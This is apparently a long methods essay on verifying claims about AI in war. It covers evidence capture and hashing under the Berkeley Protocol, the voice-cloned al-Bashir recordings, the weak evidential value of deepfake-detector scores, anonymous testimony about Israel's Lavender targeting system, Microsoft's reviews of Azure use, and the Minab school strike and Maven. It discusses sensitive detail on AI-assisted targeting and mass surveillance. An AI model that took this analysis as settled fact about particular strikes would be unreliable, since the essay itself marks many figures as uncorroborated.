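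In the preliminary assessment, the investigator decides whether an item is worth collecting. It should be relevant, reliable on its face and safe to download, and the investigator should know what legal duties come with holding it, such as protecting personal data. If a clip is likely to disappear, such as a supposed leak on an anonymous channel, the Protocol calls for saving it first and finishing the checks later.

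Collection covers eight things for each item. The first three are the Berkeley Protocol's minimum for evidence in court:

1. the web address;
2. the page's HTML source code, which holds more than the visible page;
3. a capture of the full page, showing the date and time;
4. the video, image or sound file itself;
5. metadata, such as the uploader's user ID, the upload time and the hashtags;
6. context, such as the comments and the uploader's profile;
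7. details of the collection, including who did it, from which IP address, under what virtual identity and at what time by an accurate clock;
8. a hash of the content.

A hash can show whether a file has changed since it was collected. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but capitalising the first letter produces a string that begins 185f8db3. If a defence lawyer suspects that somebody edited a saved clip, an analyst can compute its hash again and compare it with the one from the day of collection.

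Two files that sound identical can have different hashes. Platforms usually recompress uploads, so the same recording downloaded from TikTok and from Facebook would probably give two hashes even if nobody had tampered with it. The investigator has to store the original hash where whoever holds the file can't change it, because someone with access to both could alter the recording and replace the hash to match.

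The custody log records how the copies are related. Suppose an analyst downloads a clip at 10:04 and logs its hash. At 10:20 she copies it to a separate drive, and the copy has the same hash. At 14:00 a colleague extracts the sound and filters out some noise. That produces a new file with a new hash, and the log entry names the filter and the copy the colleague started from. The original download is the evidentiary copy, which nobody edits. Analysts work only on the other copies, so a mistake at 14:00 doesn't change the evidentiary copy.

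Files also decay, and the devices that read them become obsolete. The Protocol repeats the usual advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in another place, and suggests periodically recomputing the hashes of random samples. These precautions protect the file but do not show whether its content is true, so a forged recording can have a perfect custody log.

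### Verifying the al-Bashir recordings

The Protocol splits verification into analysis of the source, the file and the content, and it has investigators check the results against one another.

In source analysis, an investigator traces an item to its first appearance and examines the poster's history, affiliations and likely motives. The Voice of Sudan was anonymous, but that proves little by itself, since a person with a genuine secret recording would also want to hide. DailyAI's *Fake audio of ex-Sudanese president Omar al-Bashir appears on TikTok* describes the Voice of Sudan's output as a mix of old press conferences, news snippets and the supposed leaks, and the older material may have made the rest look more credible. The BBC's reporters also consulted experts on Sudan, who could judge whether the recordings were plausible, but a competent forger would try to make them so.

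Technical analysis covers the file itself, chiefly its metadata and any signs of editing. It often reveals little about files from social media, because platforms may strip the original metadata during upload. The sound of the al-Bashir clips did not help much either. Many were grainy, as a covert recording would be, but a forger might add noise to hide the flaws in a cloned voice. Graininess is about as likely in a fake as in a real leak, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

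The decisive evidence was the content of the recordings. According to an editor's note in the AI Incident Database, they allegedly reused livestreams by a Sudanese commentator, with voice-cloning tools imitating al-Bashir.

Some voice-cloning programs generate speech from a typed script. Others convert a recording of one speaker into another person's voice, keeping the original words, pauses and rhythm. A converted clip should therefore stay in sync with its source when the two are played together, and their waveforms should show speech and silence at the same points. Recordings of two people reading the same text separately would fall out of sync within seconds.

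A match does not by itself show which recording is the copy. The commentator could in principle have been repeating a genuine leak, so the investigator has to compare dates. The Berkeley Protocol warns that the earliest copy an investigator can find online may not be the first that existed, because people may have shared it by email or private message beforehand. The commentator is less likely to have been repeating a leak in a livestream, because that would have meant imitating a secret recording pause for pause while speaking live.

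The match is excellent evidence that al-Bashir did not speak those words, but slightly weaker evidence of AI involvement, because a gifted impressionist might have re-performed the commentator's speeches. Reproducing the original timing across several recordings would be extremely hard, so voice-conversion software is by far the most likely explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Omar al-Bashir* page still calls the audio "purported" AI, which is more cautious than the evidence requires.

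The investigation did not establish who made the recordings, which program they used or whom they were working for, if anyone. The match doesn't implicate the commentator, because anyone can record a public livestream. Guessing based on who stood to benefit would be risky, since Sudan's war had produced several kinds of fakes. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* mentions a March 2024 recording in which the head of the army appeared to order the killing of civilians. The AI Incident Database's editors also note that Sudanese satirists had used deepfake tools, and that other people later treated some of their jokes as serious disinformation.

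The Protocol includes identifying an item's author or uploader in source analysis, but acknowledges that investigators will not always succeed. In the last phase, investigative analysis, they can also map the connections between people, accounts and incidents. They might look for other accounts that posted the same clips within minutes, or for changes in political line that coincided with those of one side in the conflict. They would probably need TikTok's records to name the person behind the account.

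### Why a detector score is weak evidence

An investigator could also have run the recordings through an AI detector. Developers train these programs on real and synthetic media to score how closely a new file resembles the synthetic kind. The score is weak evidence even when the detector is fairly accurate, because AI-made clips may be a small share of disputed clips.

Suppose that 5 per cent of disputed clips are AI-made, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the genuine ones. For 1,000 clips the results would be:

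| | AI-made | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged clips, about 32 per cent, are AI-made. The flag is still useful because it raises the probability that a clip is AI-made from 5 per cent to 32. Its likelihood ratio is 9, so by Bayes' rule the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19. A flagged clip would be 90 per cent likely to be AI-made only if half of all disputed clips were AI-made. To raise the probability from 5 per cent to 95, a detector with the same catch rate could wrongly flag only about one in 400 genuine clips.

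Nobody knows the true share of AI-made clips, and it varies by source. The starting figure should be higher for an anonymous channel's leaks of a vanished president than for a news agency's photographs. A second detector may also add less than expected, because the compression or blur that misleads one detector will often mislead the other. If their errors were independent, two flags would raise the probability to 81 per cent. By comparison, if an investigator judged a match like the one with the livestreams to be 1,000 times more likely for a fake than for a genuine recording, that finding alone would raise the probability from 5 to 98 per cent.

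The error rates in this example are invented. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, measured real ones on 232 images and 173 videos from social media, mostly related to American politics, including genuine items that people had called deepfakes. Academic and government detectors did badly. Commercial tools did better on images, where the best was right 93.5 per cent of the time. On video, the best was right only about 77 per cent of the time, less than the roughly 81 per cent that labelling every video fake would have scored.

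Accuracy hides the figure an investigator most needs, which is how often a tool flags genuine footage. It can be worked out from the other published rates, which imply that 141 of the videos were fake and 32 genuine:

| Tool, tested on video | Fakes caught (of 141) | Genuine videos wrongly flagged (of 32) | Chance that a flagged clip is AI-made, if 5 per cent of clips are |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 117 | 19 | 7% |
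| Hive | 48 | 3 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 2 | 35% |

These rates are rough because the test included only 32 genuine videos. (One sentence in the paper describes Hive's errors as real videos mistaken for fakes, but the accuracy figure fits only the reverse, which is the reading used here.) AI or Not flagged 83 per cent of the fakes but also 59 per cent of the genuine videos, so a flag was very weak evidence that a video was fake. GPT-5, a chatbot rather than a specialised detector, looks best, possibly because such chatbots can look things up online. If it found an existing fact-check, its verdict only repeated that work and shouldn't count as a second source.

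These results date from September 2025, and both generators and detectors have changed since. Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, told Columbia Journalism Review that detectors go out of date if their training data lacks the newest kinds of fake. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a severe case of detection failure. Researchers generated 16,038 videos of crisis events and kept the 633 that all five human reviewers had taken for real. One detector, BusterX++, caught 3.9 per cent of these and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the matching genuine videos, so a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that a video was real. The 633 videos were the most deceptive of a large batch, so these figures don't describe the average fake.

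Fake audio may be easier to detect. The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots for *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). The two best audio tools recognised synthetic voices with high confidence even after heavy alteration. Such a tool might well have caught the al-Bashir recordings. The newspaper still concluded that users should back up any detector's result with other research.

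Recordings from war zones are harder to verify. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, runs a team of forensic experts who examine suspicious files for journalists and fact-checkers. The team received a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's war that allegedly captured military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak explain that the detectors could not reach a conclusion because radio speech often sits at different frequencies from the audio in their training data. In a Cambodian case that anlen (2025) describes in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, some tools could not handle the Khmer language. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36 per cent of the team's cases had no reliable result. Experts can honestly report such cases as inconclusive,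 which a website that always gives a percentage cannot do.

### Genuine footage dismissed as AI-made

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. After he gave a press briefing on 12 March, social media users called it AI-made and circulated a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers. PolitiFact checked the footage and found five fingers on each hand throughout. On 15 March, he posted a video of himself getting a coffee and chatting with an aide (Reuters, *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*, 2026).

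That video was genuine, and people dismissed it too. The chatbot Grok called it a deepfake in a reply that NDTV quoted. Users shared a result from the AI detector Hive rating the video 96.9 per cent likely to be AI-generated, and some treated it as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, report that comparisons with other pictures and videos of the same café confirmed the footage. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background, and this seems to have triggered Hive's score.

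So Hive may have been right that software had altered some of the pixels, but its users were wrong to infer that the scene had never happened. The label "AI-generated" can mean either, and the companies differ on how much alteration qualifies. When Blachez and colleagues used AI to brighten 15 real war photographs and blur their backgrounds, detection tools flagged between 27 and 93 per cent of them, depending on the tool.

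The testers also ran the untouched originals through the same five detectors, which labelled genuine photographs AI-made in 10 of 75 checks, or 13 per cent. Six of those errors came from ScamAI, while Hive and Sightengine made none. But Sightengine also detected only 5 of 15 pictures that the testers had altered to change their meaning, for instance by making a ship appear to sink. It may avoid false alarms simply because it seldom flags anything. Fifteen photographs are a small sample, but mistaking genuine photographs for AI-made ones is worrying. The head of ZeroGPT, one of the companies tested, said that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting cause false alarms and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of them.

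Some people make up forensic evidence instead of using an AI detector. On 1 March 2026 Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran for a state-affiliated Iranian news outlet. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes how a self-described visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, with answers from two chatbots, as evidence that the photographs were AI-generated. Two specialists who looked at the heatmaps said they did not resemble real ones, and one believed AI had generated them. Kouchari published his unedited originals next to the processed versions and later deleted the post.

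Better evidence was already available. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position and captured different victims. Both men were working for the same photo agency, so they were not fully independent, and a sceptic could suspect the agency. Still, faking two sets of pictures from different angles that matched in place, people and light would have been far harder than faking one striking image.

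A dispute over a photograph in The New York Times shows why investigators should obtain the original file. The photograph showed crowds in Tehran after the announcement of a new supreme leader. A group calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed that it bore signs of manipulation, in a thread that drew over 600,000 views. The group had used error level analysis, which looks for areas of an image that respond differently to compression. According to anlen and Alimardani, it had run the test on a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons still visible. The compression in a screenshot has no bearing on whether the original is authentic. The newspaper's spokesperson made the same objection in TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* and said the photograph was genuine. Comparing hashes would have shown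 that the group was not examining the published file.

Proving that footage is genuine is harder than proving it is fake. A single slip by the forger, such as reusing a livestream, can prove a recording is fake, but no single feature proves that nobody manipulated it. As anlen and Wojciak point out, even experts who are sure a video is authentic can struggle to produce evidence for it. They usually have to rely on outside corroboration, such as footage from a second camera or other pictures of the same café.

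Proving that footage is real also doesn't settle the main question about AI weapons, which is whether software chose the target. DW confirmed that video of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, was genuine after posts had placed it in Pakistan, but such a video cannot show how the target was chosen, because that happened earlier, on somebody's screen. Investigators can establish where and when a strike happened by matching landmarks in the footage to a map, known as geolocation, and by using shadows to work out the time of day.

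### Courtroom rules and newsroom deadlines

Reporters can object that rules written with courts in mind are too demanding for their work. A false claim may reach millions in an afternoon, and according to Tal Hagin, an open-source researcher cited by anlen and Alimardani, even professional newsrooms could not keep up with the number of fakes in the Iran war. A reporter who spends that afternoon on source code, custody entries and separate storage systems leaves the claim unanswered. Many of the newsrooms closest to a war also lack the staff and money for long-term archives. The Berkeley Protocol acknowledges that its documentation requirements may be more rigorous than those usual in journalism.

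The Berkeley Protocol says investigators should adapt its methods to their circumstances. A screenshot or a PDF may be enough for internal notes, and only material with possible value as evidence needs the fuller capture, much of which software can do automatically. But a reporter can't always tell which clip a court will want, and if a platform deletes the video before then, the reporter's copy may be the only one left. The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar used open-source material in its findings, then handed its information to a body with a mandate for judicial investigation. The Gambia also relied on the mission's reports in its genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice.

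The objection is reasonable for most of the storage rules but weak for capture. A newsroom can tidy up its custody log later or hand the files to an archive, but it can't save a page that no longer exists. Saving the file, address, upload time and a hash takes a few minutes. For a clip like those on The Voice of Sudan, the upload time could decide the case, because without it nobody could show that the commentator had spoken before the clip was posted.

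Verification is harder to speed up, and a deadline doesn't reduce the evidence a claim needs. A reporter with only a detector score by the evening can still publish that a channel is circulating recordings said to be of al-Bashir, that nobody has confirmed them, and that the person behind the channel is anonymous. All of that would have been accurate in August 2023, before anyone had publicly exposed the voice as a fake.

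## Israel's Lavender system: relying on anonymous insiders

People who choose an army's targets can explain things that video of a strike cannot show, but they seldom agree to be named during a war. *'Lavender'*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, reports the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The article appeared on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The officers said the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as bombing targets.

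All six officers had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked directly with AI-generated targets. Unlike the Libya panel, Abraham often says how many confidential sources made a claim, and he refers to five of the officers by letter. Readers can therefore see that some claims have more support than others.

### What the officers described

The officers said the army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software then looked for similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army set the rating above which a person became a potential target.

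Before the war, the army allowed attacks on people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers compiled the evidence against each commander manually. After 7 October, it allowed such attacks on every member of Hamas's military wing, although it did not know who most of the junior members were. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when a targeted man had entered his family home, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night.

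| Figure | Who gave it | Published document |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Four officers | None |
| About 90 per cent accuracy | "Sources", number not stated, including B. | None |
| 20 seconds to review a target | B. alone | None |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | One officer for each number | None |

The best-supported figure, 37,000, is the peak number of people Lavender marked, not the number bombed or killed. B., a senior officer, said the number "changed all the time" depending on the definition of a Hamas operative. A Yahoo story listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 672* nevertheless changed "as many as 37,000" to "at least 37,000" and described the report as "confirmed by the Guardian".

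The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) used the same six interviews as Abraham, who had shared them before publication, so it does not independently confirm his account. The Guardian's own sources mainly described how the army had approved targets in earlier wars. The two articles also attribute some quotations differently. Abraham credits B. with both the 20-second figure and the remark that the machine "did it coldly", while The Guardian attributes them to two different officers. The Guardian also joins a sentence from B. to one from A. as if one person had said both. Anyone counting witnesses would therefore get a different total from each article.

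The 20 seconds B. described covered only a check that the marked person was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Permission to bomb still depended on a separate estimate of civilian deaths, so the 20 seconds were not the total time people spent on a strike.

### What "90 per cent accurate" means

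The officers said that staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. With a sample of 300, the true rate would probably lie between 86 and 93 per cent. That sampling error is small and matters less than what the staff counted as a correct answer.

Abraham describes the check in one passage as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", and in another treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. A clerk in the Hamas government would count as a correct identification under the first description but an error under the second. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers and staff of the Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have marked the system's mistakes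 as correct.

Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent and its list of 37,000 people may come from different settings of the software, so the number of people wrongly marked may not be 3,700. B. said that a lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. According to The Guardian, American and Israeli pre-war estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 were genuine militants, Lavender would have correctly marked 33,300. Islamic Jihad's members could account for the excess, but only if the software had found nearly every fighter in Gaza. More likely, the error rate was above 10 per cent when the list was at its peak, or the army was using a broader definition of a militant.

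### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its written reply to The Guardian on its website. The IDF accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and maintained that it aimed its strikes only at military targets. It argued that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets under the law of war, and said its policy on this had not changed during the war. It also said that commanders judge whether a strike is proportionate from what they know beforehand, not from its results.

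The army denied using AI to pick out militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It also denied approving civilian deaths by category instead of assessing each strike, and rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". In that last denial, the army rejected a larger claim than the officers had made. The officers had spoken of tens of thousands of people marked and thousands killed.

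In other parts of its reply, the army described the same things differently. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The officers said the army used unguided bombs on junior targets. The army called these bombs standard weaponry that its aircraft could drop precisely, and added that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

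The reply does not mention the figures of 37,000, 90 per cent and 20 seconds, the check for men or "Where's Daddy?". These omissions don't amount to an admission, especially since the army was discussing secret systems. The Guardian's copy, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens with a sentence, absent from the army's page, that calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" without specifying which.

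The army and the officers also disagree less about human review than they seem to. In its reply, the army mostly set out rules, under which analysts "must" examine each target independently and procedures "require" an individual assessment. The officers were describing what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if people broke the rules, or if a brief check counted as an examination.

### How to weigh the officers' testimony

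A witness may be reliable on one subject and not on another. B. could know how long he spent on a target, and the officer who worked with the data team could know what went into the training data. Neither would necessarily have known why a general had approved a policy.

The officers knew especially little first-hand about the deaths. They said the army had stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets. Yet Abraham writes that Israeli strikes killed thousands of Palestinians, most of them women and children or others not involved in the fighting, "because of the AI program’s decisions". That claim about the scale of the deaths and the AI's role in them goes well beyond what six targeting officers could have seen.

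The residents he quotes can testify to deaths, but not to whether Lavender was involved. The three bombings he describes in detail all targeted senior commanders, whereas the officers said they relied on Lavender for junior militants. The article gives no evidence that Lavender had marked the intended target of any dated strike. The argument that AI contributed is stronger for the campaign as a whole, because officers could hardly have built tens of thousands of individual cases by hand in a few weeks. Even then, people decided to bomb junior militants at home and to accept so many civilian deaths.

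Motive is harder to judge because the officers had several. B. said he agreed to be interviewed partly because he thought the killing would endanger Israelis in the long run. Another had learned that a bomb meant for one man had hit a building where two other families with children were living. Officers with such regrets may be more willing than colleagues who approved of the system to talk to a magazine critical of the war, so the six may not be typical. But not all of them condemned Lavender. B. said it had "proven itself", and another officer defended accepting its errors for junior targets.

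Some statements damage the person making them, who therefore has little reason to invent them. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system entirely on his own initiative, which he later saw as a serious decision. B.'s remark that he had "zero added value as a human" is also unflattering, but it deserves somewhat less credit because shifting the decision to the machine could make him feel less responsible.

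Agreement among the officers is useful only if they did not get the story from one another. Abraham doesn't say whether he interviewed them separately or whether any had served together. Their disagreements suggest they hadn't rehearsed a common version. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another officer said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, most of these strikes came before the army gave its sweeping approval for Lavender, and the system played a much smaller role in them.

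The best support is a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023 by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of the army's intelligence unit 8200. Abraham obtained video and slides of it. The colonel described a machine that learned from lists of known militants to detect other "dangerous people". "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people took the final decisions. The army had used the machine in Gaza in May 2021.

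The lecture contradicts the army's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist. The denial is in the present tense, so it could be technically true if the army had since abandoned the software, but that seems unlikely during a war in which it needed more targets. The lecture is strong evidence that the army had such a system, but it doesn't support any of the four figures. It also supports the army's position that a person makes the decision.

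### What later reporting changed

In December 2024 The Washington Post published its own investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Three people familiar with the systems confirmed that Lavender scored Palestinians by their likelihood of belonging to a militant group. They dated its development to 2020, which corrects Abraham's statement that the army had developed it for the current war. They also said that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise a person's score. Abraham had found similar examples in a book by Unit 8200's commander, which did not mention Lavender by name.

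The Post reported more variation in human review. Vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that recommends buildings, could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked without any. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was a man. B.'s figure of 20 seconds may well be accurate for his own work, but it cannot be generalized to the whole army.

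These accounts may not be entirely independent of Abraham's. Neither publication names its sources, so the Post's witness on the check for men could be B. The pool of possible sources was small, since about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. Reporters could reduce the uncertainty without naming anyone by asking their sources whether they had spoken to other outlets and publishing the answer.

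The Post cites two sources on how many civilian deaths the army allowed per low-level Hamas member. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15, and The New York Times put it at 20. These figures are good support for the claim that the army allowed many deaths per target, though the exact limit probably changed over time.

The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that officers were apparently content with an 80 per cent probability. This could be consistent with the earlier figure of 90 per cent. If the army accepted everyone rated 80 or higher, and the ratings were accurate probabilities spread evenly up to 100, the average rating on the list would be 90. But nobody has published evidence that the ratings were accurate. The National also quotes a man named Obeid, who said the army had killed his family on the basis of AI-generated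 information. He could know that an Israeli strike had killed them, but not how the army had chosen the target.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Measuring Lavender's error rate would require the army's own records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. Even the army's records might not show what AI contributed to a particular strike. A former senior official told the Post that reports to commanders did not distinguish AI-derived intelligence from human analysts' work.

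### Microsoft checks its own records

Only the army had a full record of what Lavender had done. When a military rents computing power, the supplier also has records. In May, Microsoft (2025) responded to reports that Israel had used the company's Azure cloud service and AI products to target civilians in Gaza. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft and an outside firm found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used the technology to target or harm people.

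In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' cloud services. The clean result was therefore weak evidence against misuse. If such a review would find real misuse one time in five and never raise a false alarm, a clean result should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of misuse only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

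On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call published a more specific allegation, based on leaked Microsoft documents as well as insiders. According to the digital rights group EFF, they alleged that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Nine days later Microsoft said the report contained "additional and precise allegations" and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run a new review.

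On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported the results in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers examined the company's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft's privacy commitments prohibited it. They found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including information on the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, while the review continued.

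Microsoft had also interviewed staff and read documents in May, but the second time it knew which unit and which use of its storage to look for. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not access. The journalists' sources knew what the unit was storing, and Microsoft could check how much storage the unit had used and where.

SC Media, citing the Associated Press, wrote that the review had "confirmed" the use of Microsoft's tools for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Smith's memo is more limited. Records of storage use cannot show whether the files contain phone calls, or whose calls they are. Microsoft also reported no findings about Lavender or any strike. Its decision to cut off services to a government customer suggests that it took the evidence seriously, though employees and the public were also pressing it to act.

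The files may have been gone by then. GeekWire, citing the Guardian, reported that the data had been moved in early August and that Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The supplier keeps invoices and old emails after a customer leaves, so these may outlast the files.

### Contracts and procurement records

Reporters can look for such traces without a leak. In September 2026 the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), an association of reporting organisations, published its *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare*. Its author, Iain Overton, advises reporters to start from the harm and work back through the systems, contracts and decisions that made it possible. For a workshop based on the guide, GIJN listed procurement records, trade databases, export licences and corporate filings as places to search.

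A British example shows how a tender can help check an insider's account. In July 2025 the Ministry of Defence published a notice seeking AI software to support targeting decisions in the British Army. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system*, the notice specified the "Decide" stage, between sensing a target and attacking it. If an anonymous officer later described software that recommended targets, the notice would confirm that the army had wanted such a tool, and the list of contractors would give a reporter more people to ask. It would not show that the software worked or that anyone had used it in a particular attack.

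Contracts are most useful for testing details that an insider could get wrong. A reporter might ask which product the unit used, what month it started using it and where it stored the data, then check the answers against an invoice or contract obtained from someone else. If the contract was already public, the reporter should also ask whether the insider had read it, because an account taken from a document cannot corroborate it.

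Investigators can also check quantities against storage invoices. Calcalist reports that Unit 8200 had an unofficial mantra of "a million calls an hour". Suppose the average call lasted three minutes and the unit compressed it to 16 kilobits per second, a plausible rate for speech. Each call would take up 360 kilobytes, and a year of calls would fill about 3,150 terabytes. An invoice for a tenth of that would suggest that the mantra was a goal, or that the unit soon deleted most calls. A matching invoice would make the insider more credible, but it wouldn't show what was in the files.

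For Lavender, this method would probably turn up only indirect evidence. According to the Post, Unit 8200's leaders debated hiring a contractor such as the data-mining firm Palantir for their data tools, but decided to build their own. There may be no tender for Lavender itself, but the unit would have needed computers or cloud services to run it, and the companies that supplied them may have kept the invoices.

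## The Minab school strike and Maven in Somalia: did AI contribute to the harm?

The officers who described Lavender could explain how the army used it, but they could not connect it to any dated strike. For the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, investigators know the date, the weapon and roughly how many people died, but they have not shown whether AI made any difference.

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during classes. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been part of the compound until a wall separated them about ten years earlier.

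### What is known about the strike

The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Footage showed a Tomahawk, and only the United States was firing Tomahawks in that war (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). Two sources told CBS News that Israel's military was not operating in the area at the time (*Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike*). By 11 March a preliminary US military inquiry had concluded that American forces carried out the strike, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

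Those officials were anonymous, but they contradicted their own president, Donald Trump, who had just blamed Iran. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, publicly conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. By June, Trump was saying "Nobody did that on purpose", according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). In September the military had still not formally accepted responsibility.

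Satellite images show that the mistake was avoidable. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school's separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

The death toll took longer to settle. Early reports gave at least 165 or 175 dead, and Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils, and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. These two counts are close, but the mission may have relied partly on the prosecutor's list. News reports usually call the building a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

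In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission rejected the possibility that the United States had hit the school by accident while attacking the base next door. Planners could still have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. The mission had written to Washington three times and received no answer, and the State Department later said it did not consider the report credible.

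### What "Maven" refers to

Most claims about AI at Minab concern Maven, a name that covers two things. Project Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software pick out people and vehicles in drone video. The Maven Smart System is a later platform, built by Palantir, that combines drone, satellite and other intelligence on one screen. Kraus (2026) traces how the platform grew out of the project in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

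Albergotti (2026) describes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* how the Maven Smart System lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Maven can also suggest targets, help rank them and use language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven in the Iran campaign.

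An investigator who reads that the military "used Maven" for a strike has to find out what the software did. It may have recognised an object in an image, proposed the target, used a language model to summarise a file, or only shown an officer a map.

### How the claim about AI changed

Within days of the Minab strike, people suspected that AI had contributed to it. Anthropic and the Pentagon had just had a public dispute over how the military could use Claude, and reports had linked Claude to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. These were good reasons to ask about AI's role but not evidence about the Minab strike itself. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how much AI was used in the Iran strikes.

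Some accounts treated AI's contribution to the harm as a fact. According to a 13 March entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Maven's recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack on a school". The text of the entry, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), is labelled "AI generated". The stated reason for including the case was that an article described the American military's use of AI to support targeting in the war, which is a much weaker claim than that Maven contributed to the attack.

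Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

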